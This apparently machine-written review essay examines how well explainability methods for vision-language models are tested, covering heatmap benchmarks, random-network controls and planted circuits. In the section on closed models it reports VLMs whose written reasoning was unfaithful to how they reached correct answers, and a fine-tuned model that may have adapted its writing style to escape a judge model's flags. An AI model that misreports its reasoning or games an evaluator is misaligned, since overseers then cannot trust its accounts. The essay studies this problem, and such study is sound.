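The network in CLEVR-XAI has 12 layers and chooses from 28 possible answers. Ky and colleagues tested VLMs with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Even at that size, gradient-based methods needed so much memory that the team limited images for Qwen2.5-VL to 313,600 pixels, equivalent to 560 × 560. A small nodule might be hard to see at that resolution, so a hospital might have to explain the model's response to a lower-resolution image than the model normally receives.

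Some explainers can be run on a test model but not on a deployed one. Ky and colleagues left out MultiSHAP because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of image patches and words. GridVQA-X had tested MultiSHAP on MDETR, but even a perfect score there wouldn't have made it practical for a current VLM.

Free text creates a different problem. A classifier has one score for each possible answer, and an explainer can trace that score back to the input. A VLM that writes a report produces a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, each a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole sequence is

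$$f(I,T) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid I, T, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $I$ is the image and $T$ is the prompt. If a sentence has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.35. A heatmap for that number would mix the evidence for the diagnosis with the model's choice of wording.

Explaining one token at a time doesn't fully solve this. Once the model has written "pneumo", the preceding text may make "thorax" almost certain even without the X-ray. A faithful heatmap for "thorax" could then be nearly empty, even though the X-ray determined the diagnosis. Ky and colleagues mostly avoided the issue by explaining a single short answer, such as "Yes" or "B", so their results don't show which explainer would work best on a written report.

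### Planted and learned mechanisms

Khan and colleagues tested their agent, HyVE, on a natural circuit and on planted circuits, where they ran it both with and without the interventions that check its proposals. The table gives the quality of its descriptions from 0 to 1. The last column shows the reported counts for Llama-3-8B converted to the same scale, with half a point for each partly correct description.

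| Model running HyVE | Planted circuits | Planted circuits, no checks | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Removing the checks lowered the scores on planted circuits by only 0.01–0.07. An agent could therefore do almost as well by observing a component and making a sensible guess. The planted circuits contain few of the misleading components that Gemini mistook for causes in Llama-3-8B, so the benchmark was a poor test for this error.

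The comparison is limited because language models graded the descriptions of planted circuits, while people graded those for Llama-3-8B, and because there were only ten components. Claude and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the natural circuit, so moving to a natural model doesn't always lower a method's score.

Natural circuits have another disadvantage as tests, because an agent may have read about them during training. Khan and colleagues therefore excluded two tasks about one well-known circuit from the benchmark. They chose a Llama-3-8B circuit whose description appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the models running HyVE, so the models are less likely to recall it.

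Other comparisons give mixed results. MAIA's descriptions beat MILAN's on artificial neurons and, on average, predicted the activations of real CLIP neurons better. Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best method for finding a circuit in GPT-2 was the worst at recovering a known circuit. They take the clear differences between methods on their benchmark as evidence of real progress in the field, but whether higher scores mean progress in understanding natural models depends on what the benchmark measures.

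Natural models may also have several mechanisms for the same behaviour, whereas the training of these planted circuits discourages such redundancy. An explainer that tests one mechanism at a time may therefore miss them all on a natural model. The circuit that researchers report can also vary with their methods, as the title of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) indicates.

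### Closed models

Most commercial VLMs don't give users access to gradients or internal activations, and often not to answer probabilities either. Users therefore can't run AttnLRP, Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients on them, however well these methods score on open models. A hospital could run one of these methods on an open VLM instead, but it would have to assume that the open model and the commercial one work alike.

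Users can still edit the input and see whether the answer changes. If the model's answers vary, they can also estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question repeatedly. With 100 repetitions, the standard error can be as high as 5 percentage points. Calculating Synergistic Faithfulness this way would take 6,200 requests for one question and one explainer, because it requires 62 versions of each input.

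The model's written reasoning takes much less work to examine. *SpatialChain* (2026) audits the reasoning of nine VLMs on spatial questions, including the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four of them answered at least 79% of questions correctly but had shortcut rates above 39%. A shortcut is a correct answer whose reasoning a judge model marked as unfaithful. On 198 items, the judge agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

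However, neither the judge nor the annotators had access to the VLM's computation. Their agreement shows that the judge rates the reasoning much as people do, which is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and InternVL3.5-8B, the quality of the reasoning did not significantly predict whether the answer was correct. *SpatialChain* describes one model's failure as terse output and the other's as verbose, decorative reasoning. A terse model may have carried out steps that it didn't write down, and a judge given only the text can't determine whether it did.

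Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the benchmark's data reduced its shortcut rate to 22% and improved its accuracy on similar questions by 6.2 percentage points. The gain in accuracy suggests that training changed more than how the model writes its reasoning. But the study also reports that the model may have specialised in style, so the shortcut rate may have fallen partly because the model now writes its reasoning in a form that the judge is less likely to mark as a shortcut.

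### Do explainers keep their order?

If a benchmark measures a general quality of explainers, explainers that do well on it should also do well elsewhere. Four types of explainer appear in both CLEVR-XAI and the benchmark by Ky and colleagues.

| Explainer | CLEVR-XAI: mass accuracy | Synergistic Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (AttnLRP on the VLMs) | 0.85 | 0.102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.089 |
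| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.084 |
| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.073 |

LRP comes first and Grad-CAM last of the four on both benchmarks. The benchmarks rank five of the six pairs of methods in the same order, but this is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of four methods would match on at least five pairs one time in six. AttnLRP's lead is also fragile, because it scored only 0.001 above attention rollout overall and came third behind two rollout methods on CVBench and MMStar. Rollout methods need attention layers, so Arras and colleagues could not have run them on their network.

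The remaining pair shows how much the choice of version matters. Integrated Gradients clearly beat gradient × input on CLEVR-XAI, but the two nearly tied on the VLMs. For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues used the grey baseline and between 300 and 30,000 steps per picture. They made use of the fact that the relevances should add up to the difference between the network's scores for the picture and the baseline:

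$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

They added steps until the error in this sum fell below 1%, and discarded the pictures where it stayed higher. Ky and colleagues used a black baseline and five steps, which probably gives a much rougher approximation.

A black baseline also makes the two methods more alike. If the baseline is zero, they become

$$R_i^{\text{IG}} = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad R_i^{\text{G×I}} = x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

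Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both multiply the input by a gradient. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients averages that gradient over images ranging from black to the full picture, while gradient × input takes it only at the full picture. On CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients with this baseline scored 0.27, well below the 0.43 for gradient × input. The change in the methods' ranking on the VLMs may therefore come from the baseline rather than from the larger models.

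The other names in the table also refer to different procedures. The best LRP version on CLEVR-XAI used a special rule for the input layer. AttnLRP has rules for attention layers, but the CLEVR-XAI network has no such layers. Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer of the small network but the seventh layer of each VLM's language model. One score measures how much relevance falls on an object, while the other measures how patches and words act together. LRP's good results on both are a reason to try it early on a new VLM, but not a reason to trust a particular heatmap.

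Older benchmarks disagree more sharply. Guided Backprop failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues and Grad-CAM passed it, but on CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backprop did fairly well and Grad-CAM came last. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network's weights takes the test too far from the prediction the explainer should explain. They make a similar objection to Remove and Retrain, a test that deletes the pixels an explainer ranks highest, retrains the network and measures the loss of accuracy. In that test, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did no better than random.

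Some of these results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The randomisation test checks whether a heatmap changes with the network's weights, and CLEVR-XAI checks whether it covers the right object. Guided Backprop placed 72% of its relevance on objects and 58% on the named object, so about four-fifths of the relevance on objects was on the right one. An edge detector couldn't do this, because its output doesn't depend on the question. Guided Backprop's heatmaps must therefore depend on something in the small network, even though the method failed the randomisation test on an image classifier.

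### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

A random network is also a useful control for descriptions of a model's internal parts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this control to test descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. An automated pipeline then describes each feature and scores how well the description fits the feature's activity.

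One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models of various sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, both kinds of model scored similarly, even though the random versions had learned nothing from text.

The feature descriptions for the random networks could still be accurate. A random network treats the word "ball" differently from other words because the input is different. An SAE might find a feature that responds to "ball", and the description "the word ball" would then predict the feature's activity well, even though the feature reflects the input text and not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found features that matter to the model's computation. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract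 the features are.

Their comparison differs from the randomisation test for heatmaps, which checks whether the explanation itself changes. An SAE could find completely different features in a trained and a random network and still get the same average score for both. The result is therefore evidence against the score, but not necessarily against every description.

Heap and colleagues tested language models, so their finding may not hold for VLMs, though the same problem could easily arise there. An untrained image encoder still responds differently to red and blue pictures, so an accurate label such as "red things" for one of its neurons would not show that the encoder had learned the concept of red. Descriptions of a trained VLM's neurons are more convincing if they score clearly better than descriptions of neurons in the same network with random weights.

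### Known answers or useful results

Belsare and colleagues describe GridVQA-X as a "necessary stress test" for explainers before anyone trusts them in high-stakes settings. This is a reasonable minimum, because if an explainer gives the wrong answer when the right one is known, a user needs a special reason to believe it when the answer is unknown. But the test must concern the same kind of claim that the user wants to trust. GridVQA-X reports a failure to separate paired models, which counts against a heatmap only if the two models use different objects in the pictures being compared.

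The case for a compulsory test would weaken if its results didn't predict how well methods work on real models. Suppose researchers tested 20 explainers on a model with known answers, then used each to predict how edits to new pictures would change a real VLM's answers. If the explainers that failed the first test predicted these changes as well as those that passed, failing it would be a poor reason to reject a method.

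Others judge methods by what people can do with them on real models. For example, users of MultiViz traced LXMERT's colour errors to swapped colour channels. Yan, Cui and colleagues (*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, 2025) sort CLIP's features by whether they respond more strongly to images, to text or about equally to both. They then edit the features to reduce gender bias in classification and to control image generation. Such results have an advantage over tests on toy models because they concern a model that people actually use.

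A wrong explanation can still lead to a useful result. Deleting a feature labelled "gender" might reduce bias even if the feature actually responds to hair length. It is therefore important to compare the result with the effect of editing randomly chosen features, as Yan and colleagues did in one experiment.

| Features removed from CLIP | Image classification | Text classification |
|---|---|---|
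| None | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| 426 image features | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| 426 random features | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| 554 text features | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| 554 random features | 75.6% | 69.3% |

All four comparisons with random features go in the expected direction, which supports the sorting. But the differences are at most one percentage point, so most of the damage came from removing hundreds of features, regardless of their labels. Yan and colleagues also found that CLIP's image features did not respond to more coherent sets of images than its text features did, which they interpret as a sign that information from the two modalities is highly entangled in CLIP. SAE features scored better, and they take the agreement with earlier research on SAEs as support for their scoring method. The results from Heap and colleagues weaken that support, because SAEs can also score well on random networks, at least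 with the measures used for language models.

If random or deliberately wrong explanations were repeatedly as useful in practice as real ones, that would be strong evidence against judging methods by usefulness alone. The two approaches can also support each other. The hospital could train a copy of its own VLM to rely on a planted tag, check that the copy does so, and see whether the explainer finds it. Because the copy would have the same size and architecture as the deployed model, the hospital would have to assume much less about how similar the two are. It would still have to assume that the explainer finds shortcuts the deployed model learned on its own as easily as the planted one.

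### Agarwal's case against separate explanations

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on explanations of one modality at a time, because these systematically misrepresent how multimodal models work. In one of his examples, a speaker says positive words in a sarcastic tone, and a model classifies the sentiment as negative. A text explainer that highlights the positive words would not show that the tone had reversed their effect.

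The word "misrepresent" is fair if a reader takes the highlights as the whole explanation. But a separate heatmap can also be correct but incomplete, showing which pixels matter for a given question without showing how their importance would change with another question. Agarwal himself calls separate maps shown side by side "better than nothing".

Some of his evidence is less specific to multimodal models than he suggests. He cites an experiment by Neo and colleagues on identifying objects with VLMs. Removing the image tokens that cover an object impaired identification more than removing tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients. This suggests that Integrated Gradients was a poor way to choose tokens, but the better choice was also based only on the image. His claim that multimodal models have no counterpart to circuits is also out of date, since researchers have now proposed circuits for several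 VLMs.

In a more relevant experiment of his own, he applied the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into likely words, to a model that reads both graphs and text. The predicted words changed from layer to layer for text inputs but hardly changed for graph inputs. A tool that works on one modality can therefore be uninformative about another, even within the same model.

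Agarwal proposes three requirements for multimodal explanations. The first concerns the influence of each modality. Let $\Delta f_m$ be the change in the model's output when a blank input replaces modality $m$, and let $\Delta E_m$ be the change in the explanation for that modality. He requires constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \geq 0$ such that

$$\Delta E_m \geq \alpha_m\, \Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

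for every input. If the output is a probability, $\Delta f_m$ can't exceed 1. Setting both constants to 1 then makes the right-hand side zero or negative, so every explainer passes. The requirement has force only if someone fixes the constants beforehand. Even then, it sets no upper limit on $\Delta E_m$. Agarwal wants an explainer to reveal when a model ignores the image, but a heatmap that changes completely when the picture goes blank would pass even if the model's answer stayed the same.

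The second requirement, which he calls synergistic faithfulness, is that keeping only the highlighted features of a modality should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing them should change it substantially. Despite the name, these tests alter only one modality at a time, so they have the same problem with redundancy as the single-modality tests that Ky and colleagues criticise. An explainer could also pass by highlighting the entire input, as long as the model needs each modality.

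The third requirement is that a small change to one modality should cause only small changes in the explanations for that modality and the others. In Agarwal's example, a slight change to a photograph left the model's caption the same, but the concept "memes" rose above "puppy" in the explanation. Such instability is a good reason to be suspicious of an explanation. But stability doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since an explainer that always returns the same map is perfectly stable. A faithful explanation of an unstable model may itself have to be unstable.

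These weaknesses are in the proposed tests and don't affect the main argument. Agarwal also calls for synthetic tasks in which each modality's contribution is known, and such tasks could test his argument. Researchers could take a model known to combine two modalities, show people either separate maps or a joint explanation, and ask them to predict the model's answers after changes to both modalities. If people who saw separate maps did as well as those who saw a joint explanation, Agarwal's case would be much weaker.

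Explanations that treat each input separately miss more when a model relies more on combining its inputs. On most of the unbalanced tasks that Hessel and Lee studied, interactions between inputs added almost nothing to accuracy, so separate explanations would probably miss little of what mattered. They would miss far more on balanced question sets such as VQA 2.0.
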